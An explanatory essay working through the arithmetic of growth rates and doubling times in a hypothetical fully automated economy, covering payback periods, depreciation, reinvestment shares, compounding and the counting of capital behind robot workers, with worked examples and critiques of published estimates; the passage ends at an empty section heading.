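# From capital cost, output and depreciation to doubling times in an automated economy

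## The question and the quantities involved

In a fully automated economy, machines do all the work, including building more machines. How fast such an economy grows depends on what its machine workers cost, what they produce, how soon they wear out and how much of their output goes into making more of them. Economists have used calculations of this kind, relating growth to saving and equipment, since the 1930s. Several researchers have now published estimates of how quickly an economy could double if artificial intelligence could do any job a person does.

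Estimates of doubling time can be hard to interpret, as two figures from one article show. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour. The robot could earn back its price in six weeks. If the owner spent all its earnings on more robots, the fleet would double in six weeks or less. Yet Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, also calculates that a fully automated economy would take about a year to double its physical output, nearly nine times as long.

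Both figures can be right. Six weeks is how long one robot takes to earn back its price in a workplace that is already built and equipped. For the whole economy to double, the workplaces have to double too, along with the machine tools, power stations and mines that supply them, and robots are a small part of the total cost. In the longer study behind the article, *The AI industrial explosion*, even if robots were free, growth would still be limited by how fast the rest of the equipment can reproduce itself.

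### Why labour limits growth today

A factory today needs people to run it, and building more factories does not increase the number of people. Binder gives this as the reason so little output goes into expansion. People consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, illustrates diminishing returns to capital with laptops. Suppose someone builds a billion of the best laptops and gives them to the workers who would gain most from a new one. Output rises, and a second billion still helps somewhat. After ten billion, the next billion makes little difference, because a laptop needs a person to use it and the number of people is limited.

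Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, where capital means equipment, buildings and other produced things that help to make further output. The effect can be roughly estimated with a standard formula used in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), in which output equals a technology constant times L^0.7 × K^0.3, where L is the workforce and K the stock of capital. With the workforce fixed, doubling the capital raises output by 23%. Doubling the output takes ten times the capital, so output per machine falls to a fifth of its earlier level. Wear also rises tenfold, while the output available to replace worn machines only doubles. Eventually replacement uses everything the economy saves, and output stops growing until the workforce expands or technology improves.

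Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the same paper by the research organisation that produced it, identifies labour as probably the only key input that cannot readily be scaled up along with the economy. Money can buy machines and buildings and fund research, but research also needs researchers.

Labour once grew with output. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that for most of the last 10,000 years a richer economy supported more people, who then produced more. From about 1880, people in richer countries chose to have fewer children as they became wealthier, so higher output no longer led to more labour.

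### When workers can be manufactured

Davidson then changes the laptop example in one way, by letting the factory also produce AI systems that do any work a person could do with a laptop. Each new laptop now has an AI system to use it, so the next billion laptops no longer sit idle.

Erdil and Besiroglu make the same change in their formula. In their model, the workforce grows the way machinery does. Investment in AI workers divided by the cost of one gives the number of new workers, and depreciation removes some of the old ones. Each time L and K both double, output doubles too. A dollar of capital therefore keeps yielding the same amount, so growth need not slow as capital accumulates.

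This argument doesn't depend on new inventions. Davidson, and Erdil and Besiroglu, also describe a more powerful process in which AI workers do research, the research makes every other input more productive, and growth speeds up from year to year. Binder deliberately leaves that process out and holds production methods fixed. A reader can often tell which kind of calculation lies behind an estimate by checking whether the doubling time stays constant, as it does when existing machines are copied, or shrinks because the machines are improved.

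Everything here assumes that machines can do the work at a competitive cost. Binder does not think current systems are close to that and reports that his own attempts to automate his job have failed.

### The inputs and the results

In this calculation, four quantities determine the growth rate and the doubling time: what a machine worker costs to build (capital cost), the value it adds each year (net output), the fraction of it that wears out each year (depreciation), and the fraction of its earnings that its owner spends on more machine workers (the reinvestment share). Higher output or a higher reinvestment share speeds growth up, while a higher capital cost or faster depreciation slows it down.

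| Term | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Worker-equivalent | The machinery or computing that does the work of one full-time human worker, about 2,000 hours a year | |
| Capital cost (c) | What it costs to build the machine worker; each use must state whether this includes the factories, power supply and buildings behind it | dollars |
| Net output (v) | The value a machine worker adds in a year after paying for energy, materials and maintenance, but before depreciation | dollars per year |
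| Depreciation rate (δ) | The share of the capital stock that wear, failure or obsolescence removes each year | per year |
| Reinvestment share (s) | The share of net output, measured before depreciation, that goes on new capital | none |
| Growth rate (g) | The continuous yearly rate at which the capital stock grows; 0.69 per year means one doubling a year | per year |
| Doubling time (T) | ln 2 divided by g, or about 0.693/g | years |
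| Output-capital ratio (A) | Net output per year divided by the capital that produces it, v/c | per year |
| Payback period (P) | The time in which net output adds up to the capital cost, c/v | years |
| Construction delay (τ) | The average time between spending on new capital and that capital starting to produce | years |
| Von Neumann growth rate | The fastest steady rate at which an economy of many industries can expand when it reinvests everything | per year |

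The worker-equivalent is easy to misapply, despite its simple definition. A year has 8,760 hours, so a robot that runs around the clock at human speed does the work of more than four full-time people. An estimate that combines the price of one robot with the yearly output of one person, or the price of one worker-equivalent with the yearly output of one robot, is wrong by that factor.

### What the dollars count

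A stock is an amount at one moment, such as the value of all the machines in a country on 1 January. A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as a year's production. The $30,000 robot is part of a stock, and the roughly $260,000 of labour it replaces each year in *The AI industrial explosion* is a flow. Dividing a yearly flow by a stock gives a number "per year", so the output-capital ratio can serve as the starting point for a growth rate.

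The size of the capital stock depends on what the author counts. Erdil and Besiroglu put the US capital stock at $70 trillion. *The AI industrial explosion* uses about $34 trillion, which covers private industry's equipment and structures and the public infrastructure that industry relies on. For the same yearly output, the smaller stock gives an output-capital ratio about twice as high.

"Output" is also ambiguous. Suppose a parts maker, which for simplicity buys nothing from anyone, sells $12,000 of motors and batteries to a robot maker, which sells the finished robot for $30,000. Gross output is the sum of the sales, $42,000, which counts the motors and batteries twice. Value added is each firm's sales minus its purchases. It is $12,000 for the parts maker and $18,000 for the robot maker, which add up to $30,000, the price of the robot. Net output as defined above is the value added of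 a machine worker. Using gross output instead would make the machines look more productive than they are. The "gross" in gross domestic product (GDP) has a different meaning. GDP is the sum of value added before subtracting depreciation.

GDP also differs from physical output, the quantity of steel, robots or electricity that an economy produces. Davidson explains that gross world product, which is GDP for the whole world, adds up everything produced in a year, weighting each item by its value. Those weights change when machines make some goods very cheap. An economy might spend half its income on manufactured goods and half on services that only people provide. If the output of goods then doubles, their price halves and the services stay the same, total output rises by 50% at the old prices but by 33% at the new ones, even though factory production has doubled in both cases. Binder therefore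 doesn't convert his results into GDP. He argues that physical output is a better guide to military power and material abundance anyway, which seems right for those purposes, but it means his growth rate isn't directly comparable with the ones economists usually quote.

### From Harrod and Domar to the AK model

Roy Harrod in 1939 and Evsey Domar in 1946 derived the same formula for an economy's growth rate in different ways. *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (Lange, Pütz and Kopp, 2016) presents both versions. Harrod divides the share of income that people save by the capital-output ratio, which is the dollars of capital needed per dollar of yearly output. Domar multiplies the saving share by the yearly output that a dollar of investment makes possible, which gives the same result. An economy that saves 20% of its income and needs four dollars of capital per dollar of yearly output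 can grow at 5% a year.

That rate is sustainable only if the workforce keeps pace with it. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) recalls being uncomfortable with this. If the saving rate, the capital-output ratio and the growth of the workforce were all independent constants, steady growth would happen only by luck, and most economies would spend their history in long spells of worsening unemployment or labour shortage. The relation also implied that a country with spare labour could double its growth rate by doubling its saving. Solow remembered finding that implausible, but not exactly why.

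In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), Solow traced the difficulty to the assumption that production needs capital and labour in fixed proportions. On that assumption, if saving expands capital faster than the workforce grows, more and more machines sit idle. Solow let firms substitute one input for the other, with diminishing returns to each. In the standard case, capital per worker then settles at a steady level and output grows at the rate of the workforce, plus whatever technological progress adds. Higher saving makes the economy richer and speeds up growth for a while, but does not change the long-run growth rate.

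In the growth model of Solow's 1956 paper, "capital cannot be used to produce labor," a condition that machine workers would remove. Solow states it in a footnote to reconcile two of his results. He had found cases in which no balanced growth path exists, which seemed to contradict a theorem he had proved with Paul Samuelson. In the theorem, however, every commodity could help to produce every other.

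The later AK model drops diminishing returns. Output is a constant A times capital K, and the growth rate is g = sA − δ, where s is the share of output reinvested and δ is the depreciation rate. Economists who used the model for ordinary economies had to justify the constant, which they did by counting human skills as capital. An automated economy doesn't need this broader definition because its workers are machines. Doubling the reinvestment share, a recipe for growth that Solow distrusted, then at least doubles the growth rate, and more than doubles it if there is any depreciation. Solow's 1956 paper defines output net of depreciation, so its equation for capital growth has no δ, and applying the AK formula to output measured this way subtracts depreciation twice.

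A constant A is still an assumption. Solow noted that his model, which also assumes constant returns to scale, leaves out scarce resources such as land. A shortage of these would push A down as the economy grew. Other processes could push A up. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) approximates an economy by an AK form and adds data that widen the range of tasks machines can do. In that model, growth stays finite if only capital or only data accumulates, but output can become unbounded in finite time if both do.

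### The threshold for explosive growth

The last result is one meaning of "explosive growth", but the term more often means growth above a threshold. Davidson sets the threshold at more than 30% a year for gross world product, about ten times the present rate of 3%. Erdil and Besiroglu require gross world product to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not qualify. The 30% figure is a round multiple of the current growth rate, and no economic mechanism starts at that point.

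An economy growing 30% a year, compounded annually, doubles in 2.6 years, compared with 20 to 30 years at today's growth rate. This is equivalent to a continuous growth rate of 0.26 per year. A continuous rate of 0.30 per year doubles the economy in 2.3 years and is equivalent to 35% growth compounded annually.

Davidson put the chance that AI would drive explosive growth this century at 10% or more. He combined a chance above 30% that human-level AI arrives in time with a chance above one in three that explosive growth follows if it does. Capital cost, output and depreciation bear only on the second probability, which concerns what an automated economy would do. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even. Binder's one doubling a year would be annual growth of 100%, far above the threshold for explosive growth, though he measures physical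 output and the threshold refers to gross world product.

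## From payback period to growth rate and doubling time

### One year's accounts of a robot fleet

The formula g = sA − δ follows from ordinary bookkeeping. Suppose a company owns 100 identical robots that cost $100,000 each. Every year, each robot does $60,000 of work and uses $10,000 of energy, materials and maintenance, so its net output is $50,000 a year. We assume these figures leave nothing out, though deciding what to include is often the hardest part of a real estimate. Each year 10% of the robots wear out, and for now the company spends all its net output on new ones.

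| One year's accounts | Per robot | Fleet of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Work sold | $60,000 | $6 million |
| Running costs | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Net output | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Capital lost to wear | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Growth of capital | $40,000 | $4 million |

The company buys robots at a rate of 50 a year and loses 10 a year to depreciation, so its fleet of 100 is growing at a rate of 40 robots a year, or 0.40 per year. Running costs and depreciation happen to be equal here, but running costs reduce the money available for new robots, while depreciation reduces the number of robots the company already has.

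The same steps work for any fleet. Let K be the value of the fleet, here $10 million. The output-capital ratio A is $50,000 per year divided by $100,000, or 0.5 per year. The reinvestment share s, which has no unit, is 1 here.

New capital: sAK = 1 × 0.5 per year × $10 million = $5 million per year

Lost capital: δK = 0.10 per year × $10 million = $1 million per year

Growth of capital: sAK − δK = $4 million per year

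Dividing the last line by K cancels the dollars:

g = sA − δ = 0.5 per year − 0.10 per year = 0.40 per year

The payback period P is $100,000 divided by $50,000 per year, or 2 years. Since A is 1/P, the growth rate can also be written as s/P − δ.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use the same equation for an economy whose machines can make more machines. They describe A as "how many machines a machine can build per year" when machines substitute perfectly for people. In the example, a robot builds half a robot per year. This reading holds only if the price of a robot stays the same. If robots became cheaper, the same earnings would buy more of them, so A would rise and growth would speed up.

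To get from a growth rate to a doubling time, the rate has to stay constant. It does here because purchases and losses are both fixed proportions of the fleet, so a fleet twice as large gains and loses twice as many robots. Lange and colleagues trace the exponential growth in Harrod's and Domar's models to fixed ratios of the same kind. A fleet with a continuous growth rate g multiplies by e^(gT) in T years, where e is about 2.718. Setting this equal to 2 and taking natural logarithms gives gT = ln 2, so:

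T = ln 2 / g = 0.693 / (s/P − δ)

The 0.693 has no unit and the growth rate is per year, so the doubling time is in years. Here it is 0.693/0.40, or 1.7 years. If the company reinvests only half its net output, g is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 per year and the doubling time is 4.6 years. If it reinvests a fifth, it buys 10 robots a year and loses 10, so the fleet doesn't grow.

This calculation assumes a robot is as likely to fail in its first year as in its tenth. Machines that all last a fixed number of years need a different calculation.

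### Why a payback period is not a doubling time

The fleet in the example doubles in 1.7 years, less than the 2 years each robot takes to pay for itself, because new robots also earn money to buy more. Without wear, the fleet would double in 1.4 years, or 0.693 times the payback period P.

A fleet of robots that never wear out shows where the 0.693 comes from. Each robot needs two years to earn the price of a copy. If each robot saves separately for its own copy, and each copy starts work at once, the number of robots doubles every two years, so the doubling time T equals the payback period P.

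Pooling the earnings of two robots shortens the doubling time. Their combined earnings cover the price of a third after one year, and the three robots' earnings cover a fourth eight months later, so two robots become four in 1.67 years. Ten robots become 20 in 1.44 years, and 100 become 200 in 1.39 years. A larger fleet earns the price of its next robot sooner, so that robot starts earning sooner. As the fleet grows, the doubling time approaches 0.693 × 2 = 1.386 years.

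For the same reason, a fleet of the robots Binder describes, with their six-week payback, would double in a little over four weeks, ignoring wear. Doubling would take the full six weeks only if each robot's earnings were saved separately until they covered the price of another robot.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note its publisher describes as rough, treats payback periods as doubling times. In one illustration, a factory worth $1 billion produces $1 billion of value a year, and the note infers that the capital stock could double in a year. With continuous reinvestment and no depreciation, it would double in about eight months. The time needed to build factories could lengthen this to a year, but that effect should be accounted for separately.

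A reader commenting on *The Industrial Explosion* similarly argued that a solar-powered factory that copies itself can't double faster than the energy payback time of its solar panels, which is the time a panel takes to collect as much energy as its manufacture used. But if energy were the only constraint, panels that pooled their output could double in 0.693 times the payback time.

Nuclear engineers had to make this distinction in the 1970s when planning breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use. The surplus can start another reactor. Vondy (1976), in *On Nuclear Fuel, Mass Balances, Conversion Ratio, Doubling Time and Uncertainty*, starts with the time a reactor takes to produce a surplus equal to its own stock of fuel, which is a payback period measured in fuel. For an industry that keeps using its surplus to start new reactors, Vondy multiplies this period by ln 2 to get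 the doubling time. A payback period of ten years would therefore give a doubling time of about seven. Vondy thought another simple estimate, the time one plant needs to produce the fuel for a second, was of little use for judging performance, but conceded that "its simplicity makes use attractive."

Hardie, Little and Omberg (1975) reported that engineers were using a wide range of formulas for the doubling time of breeder reactors, and that these often gave significantly different values. Ott and Borg (1977) based their most general definition on the exponential growth of fuel in a whole system of identical reactors. The doubling time of an automated economy must also be based on the exponential growth of the whole system, because it describes a growing population of machines.

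Depreciation and spending on other things can make the doubling time either shorter or longer than the payback period. Rearranging the formula gives:

T = 0.693P / (s − δP)

For the company with 100 robots, δP is 0.10 × 2 = 0.2. The doubling time equals the two-year payback period only if the company reinvests 89% of its net output, since 0.89 − 0.2 is about 0.69, or ln 2. The fleet doubles faster than this at a higher reinvestment share and more slowly at a lower one. If the company reinvests half its net output, the fleet takes 4.6 years to double, so using the payback period as the doubling time would give less than half the correct figure.

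### Continuous and yearly growth rates

A growth rate of 0.40 per year describes how fast the fleet is growing at any moment, relative to its size at that moment. Over a full year the fleet grows by more than 40%, because the output of robots added during the year helps fund the purchase of more robots.

The fleet's growth over a year depends on how often the company buys robots. If it starts with 100, saves its earnings and places one order at the end of the year, it will have 140. Buying every three months gives 146, and buying monthly gives 148. With continuous purchases, the fleet reaches 149, because e^0.40 is about 1.49. A continuous rate of 0.40 is therefore the same as growth of 49% a year.

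A fleet that places one order a year and grows 40% yearly doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.40, or 2.06 years, compared with 1.73 years for continuous growth at a 40% rate. That continuous rate produces 49% growth over a year, but dividing 0.693 by 0.49 gives 1.41 years, which is too short because 0.693 should be divided by the continuous rate. A yearly growth rate r corresponds to a continuous rate g = ln(1 + r), so r = e^g − 1.

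Economists studying ordinary economies can usually ignore the difference between continuous and yearly compounding. At 3% growth, the doubling time is 23.1 years if the rate is continuous and 23.4 years if it compounds yearly. This gap of about four months is almost the same as in the robot example. Treating a continuous rate as a yearly one adds between three and a half and just over four months to the doubling time at any growth rate up to about 1.4 per year. That error is small relative to 23 years but large when an economy doubles in one or two.

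A reader can often check whether a published growth rate is continuous or compounded yearly by comparing it with the published doubling time. *The AI industrial explosion* gives a growth rate of 0.61 per year and a doubling time of 1.1 years for an automated economy with free labour and today's use of equipment. Dividing 0.693 by 0.61 gives 1.14, so the rate is continuous and amounts to growth of 84% a year. At 61% growth compounded yearly, the economy would take almost 1.5 years to double. The paper later converts rates of 1 to 2 per year into doubling times of eight to four months, so these rates are also continuous. Yearly growth of 100% to 200% would mean doubling in twelve to about seven and a half months.

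Continuous reinvestment is an idealisation because it assumes that a new robot starts work the moment its price has been earned. Real machines take time to build and deliver, and this delay lengthens the doubling time.

### The break-even condition

A fleet stays the same size when purchases replace losses, which means sA = δ, or equivalently s = δP. In the example, the break-even reinvestment share is 0.10 per year × 2 years = 0.2. Below that share the fleet shrinks, even though every robot is profitable to run.

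The condition is easier to picture over a robot's lifetime. At a 10% yearly rate of loss, robots last ten years on average, and in that time each produces a net output of $500,000, enough to buy five robots. If the company spends a fifth of that on robots, each robot pays for one replacement. If it spends half, each pays for two and a half. In general, a robot pays for sA/δ copies of itself over its lifetime, and the fleet grows only if this number exceeds one. Even with full reinvestment, a machine must pay for itself within its average lifetime, so a robot that lasts ten years on average can't support growth if its payback period is eleven.

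With a fixed workforce and unchanging technology, diminishing returns lower A until sA equals δ and growth stops. Trammell and Korinek point out that depreciation need not stop growth when machines can reproduce themselves without diminishing returns. If sA starts above δ in such an automated economy, growth continues for as long as A, s and δ stay constant.

During the transition, workers' savings can also pay for machines. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) defines "breakaway" as the point where capital and artificial labour generate enough saving to maintain automation and extend it. Break-even requires only enough saving to replace what wears out. Before breakaway, growth in the stock of machines does not show that machines generate enough saving to fund their own expansion, because some of the money may come from wages.

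### How sensitive the doubling time is to its inputs

The table gives doubling times in years for a range of payback periods, reinvestment shares and depreciation rates.

| Payback period P (years) | δ = 0, s = 1 | δ = 0.10, s = 1 | δ = 0.10, s = 0.5 | δ = 0.10, s = 0.2 | δ = 0.25, s = 1 | δ = 0.25, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 2.3 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1.7 | 6.9 | 0.92 | 2.8 |
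| 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 | no growth | 2.8 | no growth |
| 4 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 28 | shrinks | no growth | shrinks |
| 8 | 5.5 | 28 | shrinks | shrinks | shrinks | shrinks |

Depreciation has little effect in the top row when everything is reinvested. A machine that pays for itself in six months earns enough to buy many copies before it wears out, and raising δ from zero to 0.25 lengthens the doubling time by only about three weeks. In lower rows, where payback takes longer, the same rise in depreciation can stop growth. With δ = 0.10 and everything reinvested, doubling the payback period from four years to eight makes the doubling time six times as long.

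The size of this effect follows from the formula. A 1% rise in A adds 1% of sA to the growth rate and leaves δ unchanged. As a percentage of the original growth rate, the increase is sA/(sA − δ). The doubling time is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so it shortens by about the same percentage. For the robot company, that means:

| Reinvestment share s | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (years) | Fall in T when A rises 1% | Doubling time if A is 10% lower (years) |
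|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.7 | about 1.25% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 4.6 | about 1.7% | 5.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.025 | 28 | about 5% | 55 |

A 10% error in A, which is small for estimates of this kind, adds about three months to the doubling time when the company reinvests everything, but makes the doubling time twice as long when the company reinvests a quarter. Fairly poor data can therefore be enough to estimate rapid growth, but estimating slow growth in an automated economy takes much better data, because the growth rate is then a small difference between two larger numbers, both uncertain.

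A 1% change in s has the same effect as a 1% change in A, because the two enter the formula only as a product. A 1% rise in the price of a robot has nearly the same effect in the opposite direction. A 1% error in the value of the robot's work has a larger effect, because running costs stay the same. If the work is worth $60,600 instead of $60,000, or 1% more, net output rises by 1.2%, and with full reinvestment the doubling time falls by about 1.5%.

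Forethought's note states that the growth rate will double if robots become twice as easy to make, which is exact only when there is no depreciation. If the price of the example robot fell to $50,000, A would rise from 0.5 to 1.0 per year, and the growth rate would more than double, from 0.40 to 0.90.

### Signs that a calculation has gone wrong

A few checks catch most errors in published estimates.

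- A more expensive machine gives a shorter doubling time. The ratio is upside down. A summary table in Forethought's appendix defines doubling time as yearly value added divided by the value of the capital, which gives a number per year instead of a number of years. The calculations below the table use the ratio the right way up.
- The doubling time equals the payback period, although the estimate assumes continuous reinvestment and no wear. The factor ln 2 is missing. Forethought's simplest robot example has a $100,000 robot earning $240,000 a year and gives a doubling time of about five months. The formula gives three and a half.
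- The result changes when the calculation is redone in months. The units don't match. The example robot has a net output of $4,167 a month, so A is 0.042 per month. Subtracting the yearly depreciation rate of 0.10 would make a rapidly growing fleet appear to shrink. The correct deduction is 0.0083 per month, which gives 20.8 months, or 1.7 years as before.
- Dollar totals are implausibly small or large. Forethought gives US manufacturing $2.6 billion of output and $5.4 billion of capital, where both figures should be in trillions. The error does no harm because it cancels in the ratio, but it would matter if only one figure were wrong.
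- The fleet keeps growing when purchases are too small to replace worn-out machines. Depreciation is missing. In the example, leaving it out shortens the doubling time from 1.7 years to 1.4. Trammell and Korinek subtract depreciation from the growth of capital, but omit it when they derive the growth of consumption in a special case. This makes little difference when A is large.
- With everything reinvested, growth is slower than the accounts allow. Depreciation has probably been subtracted twice. Taking $10,000 of wear off the robot's $50,000 net output and then subtracting δ as well gives a growth rate of 0.30 and a doubling time of 2.3 years.

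Two of these mistakes can offset each other, because leaving out ln 2 makes the doubling time too long and leaving out depreciation makes it too short. With full reinvestment, they cancel exactly when δP is 0.307, for example with a two-year payback period and depreciation of about 15% a year. Forethought's estimate that US manufacturing capital could double in about two years leaves out both, so the figure may be closer to correct than you would expect from its method.

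"Saving half" can also mean different things in different sources. *Data-Driven Automation* measures saving as a share of output before depreciation, as the formula here does. *The AI industrial explosion* compares two countries that could each grow at 0.80 per year, one saving everything and the other half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. That fits a growth rate of about 0.40 for the second country, half the maximum, as expected if saving is a share of the output left after replacing worn-out capital. For the robot company, saving half of the $50,000 before depreciation gives a growth rate of 0.15 and a doubling time of 4.6 years. Saving half of the $40,000 left after depreciation, on top of full replacement, gives 0.20 and 3.5 years.

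## Counting the capital and output behind each machine worker

To use the formula g = sA − δ, we need a figure for A, the net output of a machine worker divided by its capital cost. Some estimates divide the wage of the person replaced by the price of the robot. Others divide the output of the whole economy by all the capital that produces it. In the example below, the first method gives a doubling time of two and a half months, and the second gives 2.7 years, about thirteen times as long.

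### What a wage measures

In a hypothetical economy, each worker produces $150,000 a year using $450,000 of buildings, machinery, vehicles, power supply and other capital. Employers pay each worker $100,000, and the other $50,000 goes to the owners of the capital, a return of 11% a year.

In a competitive market, the wage is roughly the marginal product of labour, the amount by which output would fall if one worker left and all the equipment stayed. Trammell and Korinek explain that a rival firm would outbid an employer who paid less than this, and an employer who paid more would do better to lay the worker off. The average product, total output divided by the number of workers, is $150,000 here. It is higher than the wage because it includes what the equipment contributes.

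The first robot that can do a person's job therefore adds about $100,000 a year to output, because it works with equipment that somebody has already paid for. Later robots must share that equipment. Suppose output follows the kind of formula used earlier for diminishing returns, with an exponent of one third on capital and two thirds on labour. If robots double the workforce and nobody adds equipment, the wage falls to $79,000. If they multiply it by ten, the wage falls to $46,000.

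Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If the newcomers have the same skills as everyone else, wages return to their original level once there is enough additional capital for the larger workforce. In this economy, that takes $450,000 of capital per robot, so keeping the wage at $100,000 as robots multiply costs $450,000 plus the robot's price for each robot added. An estimate that divides today's wage by the robot's price includes the benefit of this capital but omits its cost.

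### One economy, three doubling times

Suppose a robot costs $30,000 per worker-equivalent, all capital depreciates at 6% a year, and the economy reinvests all its net output. Robots soon outnumber people by so much that we can ignore the human workforce.

Dividing the wage by the robot's price gives:

A = $100,000 per year / $30,000 = 3.33 per year

g = 3.33 − 0.06 = 3.27 per year

T = 0.693 / 3.27 = 0.21 years, or 2.5 months

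Now suppose that each robot needs exactly as much equipment as a person does. Economists call this fixed proportions. A new worker then costs $480,000, including the workplace, and produces $150,000:

A = $150,000 per year / $480,000 = 0.31 per year

g = 0.31 − 0.06 = 0.25 per year

T = 0.693 / 0.25 = 2.7 years

A third possibility is that the economy can operate with much less equipment per worker, though each worker then produces less. Economists usually represent this with a Cobb-Douglas production function, which multiplies powers of capital and labour, as in the wage example above. If the economy divides its investment between robots and equipment to grow as fast as possible, A is 1.07 per year and the doubling time is about eight months.

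| Method | Other capital per robot | Yearly output counted per robot | A (per year) | Doubling time | Doubling time with a $100,000 robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage over robot price | not counted | $100,000 | 3.33 | 2.5 months | 9 months |
| Cobb-Douglas | $15,000 | $48,000 | 1.07 | 8 months | 20 months |
| Fixed proportions | $450,000 | $150,000 | 0.31 | 33 months | 39 months |

Raising the robot's price from $30,000 to $100,000 makes the doubling time three and a half times as long when we divide the wage by the price. Under fixed proportions it adds only 19%, because most of the money goes on the workplace. (In the Cobb-Douglas case, the economy responds to the higher price by giving each robot $50,000 of equipment instead of $15,000.)

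Setting the robot's price to zero quickly shows which method produced an estimate. The fixed-proportions economy still takes two and a half years to double, while the other two methods give a doubling time of zero. Binder reports that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not change his growth rate much, as we would expect from a calculation that counts the rest of the capital. How much the price matters still depends on the robots' share of the capital. In our example that share is 6%, and a tenfold price rise would lengthen the doubling time from 2.7 years to five.

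### Deriving the Cobb-Douglas rate

Let K be the value of all capital other than robots, L the number of workers, and α the exponent on capital, here one third. Output is:

Y = B × K^α × L^(1−α)

Capital per worker is $450,000 today and output per worker is $150,000, so the constant B is 150,000 / 450,000^(1/3), or about 1,957. The same function gives labour two thirds of output, or $100,000 per worker, which matches the wage.

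Let W be the total value of capital, including robots. If a fraction f of it is equipment and the rest is robots costing c each, then K = fW and L = (1−f)W/c. Substituting these into the production function gives:

Y = B × f^α × ((1−f)/c)^(1−α) × W

Output is proportional to W, so this is an AK economy, and everything in front of W is the output-capital ratio. The best division of investment is the value of f that makes this ratio largest. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives α/f = (1−α)/(1−f), so f = α. Therefore:

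A = B × α^α × ((1−α)/c)^(1−α)

With our figures, A = 1,957 × 0.693 × 0.00079 = 1.07 per year. The 0.693 is the cube root of one third, and ln 2 happens to round to the same value.

The result f = α means that one third of all capital is equipment and two thirds is robots. Each $30,000 robot therefore works with $15,000 of buildings, tools, vehicles and power supply, one thirtieth of what a worker has now. According to the production function, the robot still produces $48,000 a year, almost a third of today's output per worker. The eight-month doubling time depends on robots being able to produce this much with so little equipment.

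At that point a robot earns $32,000 a year, two thirds of its output. Dividing $32,000 by the robot's price gives 1.07, the same as the formula. So dividing the wage by the robot's price gives the right answer, as long as it is the wage after robots have multiplied.

Today's wage applies only at the start of the process. At first the economy has far more equipment per worker than it needs, so it puts all its investment into robots. Output grows at an initial rate of 3.33 per year, ignoring wear, and the rate falls as equipment per worker declines. The first doubling of output takes three months, the second four and the third six. By the time equipment has fallen to $15,000 per worker, the workforce is 30 times as large but output is less than ten times as large.

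Trammell and Korinek derive the same output-capital ratio and show that robots are worth building only if other capital per worker exceeds cα/(1−α). For a $30,000 robot, the threshold is $15,000. Our economy already has $450,000 per worker, so robots would be worth building at any price below $900,000. Just under that price, however, A is only 0.11 and the economy takes about 14 years to double, so robots can be profitable at prices too high for rapid growth.

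### How far robots can replace equipment

The three methods differ in how easily robots can replace equipment. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of labour to equipment when labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to equipment. The elasticity is zero under fixed proportions and one under Cobb-Douglas. Dividing today's wage by the robot's price treats it as infinite, since every robot is assumed to add $100,000 however little equipment it has.

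Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour in the United States, from a review of earlier estimates by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke. They use it for a separate argument about partial automation, but it also bears on our example. A production function with constant elasticity σ, fitted to the same output, capital and wage, gives:

A = 150,000 / [α^σ × 450,000^(1−σ) + (1−α)^σ × c^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

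When σ is 0, the bracket reduces to $450,000 plus the price of the robot, as under fixed proportions. The formula doesn't work at σ = 1, but its results approach the Cobb-Douglas figure as σ gets close to 1.

| Elasticity σ | Other capital per $30,000 robot | A (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | $450,000 | 0.31 | 33 months |
| 0.45 | $97,000 | 0.50 | 19 months |
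| 0.87 | $23,000 | 0.90 | 10 months |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | $15,000 | 1.07 | 8 months |

The published elasticities therefore suggest a doubling time of 10 to 19 months for this economy. I would not treat that range as precise, because it involves cutting equipment per worker to between a fifth and a nineteenth of its present level, and the US data include no cuts close to that size. Trammell and Korinek also note that the elasticity may change with the proportions of capital and labour.

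Some equipment would be easy to share among more workers. A workshop that stands idle at night could run around the clock with robots, though a power station that already runs day and night would gain little from more operators. If the economy could use all its equipment for twice as many hours without wearing it out any faster, each worker-equivalent would need $225,000 of equipment instead of $450,000. The doubling time under fixed proportions would then fall from 33 months to 16.

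*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, which uses industry-by-industry data, allows production to become more labour-intensive and use cheaper, shorter-lived capital. Together with several other changes, this shortens the doubling time from about a year to between four and eight months. The shorter time is evidence that assuming fixed proportions is too pessimistic, but the combined figure doesn't show how much of the gain comes from replacing equipment with robots.

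We can put limits on A without knowing the elasticity. An economy with enough raw materials can always grow by copying its existing workplaces, so A is at least 0.31, the fixed-proportions figure. A can't exceed 3.33, because later robots add less than the first, and equipment earns much less per dollar than the first robot does. These limits hold for any production function with constant returns to scale and diminishing returns to each input. The range is wide, but it shows that the wage divided by the robot price is an upper limit on A, so the doubling time calculated from that ratio is a best case.

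### Which capital to count

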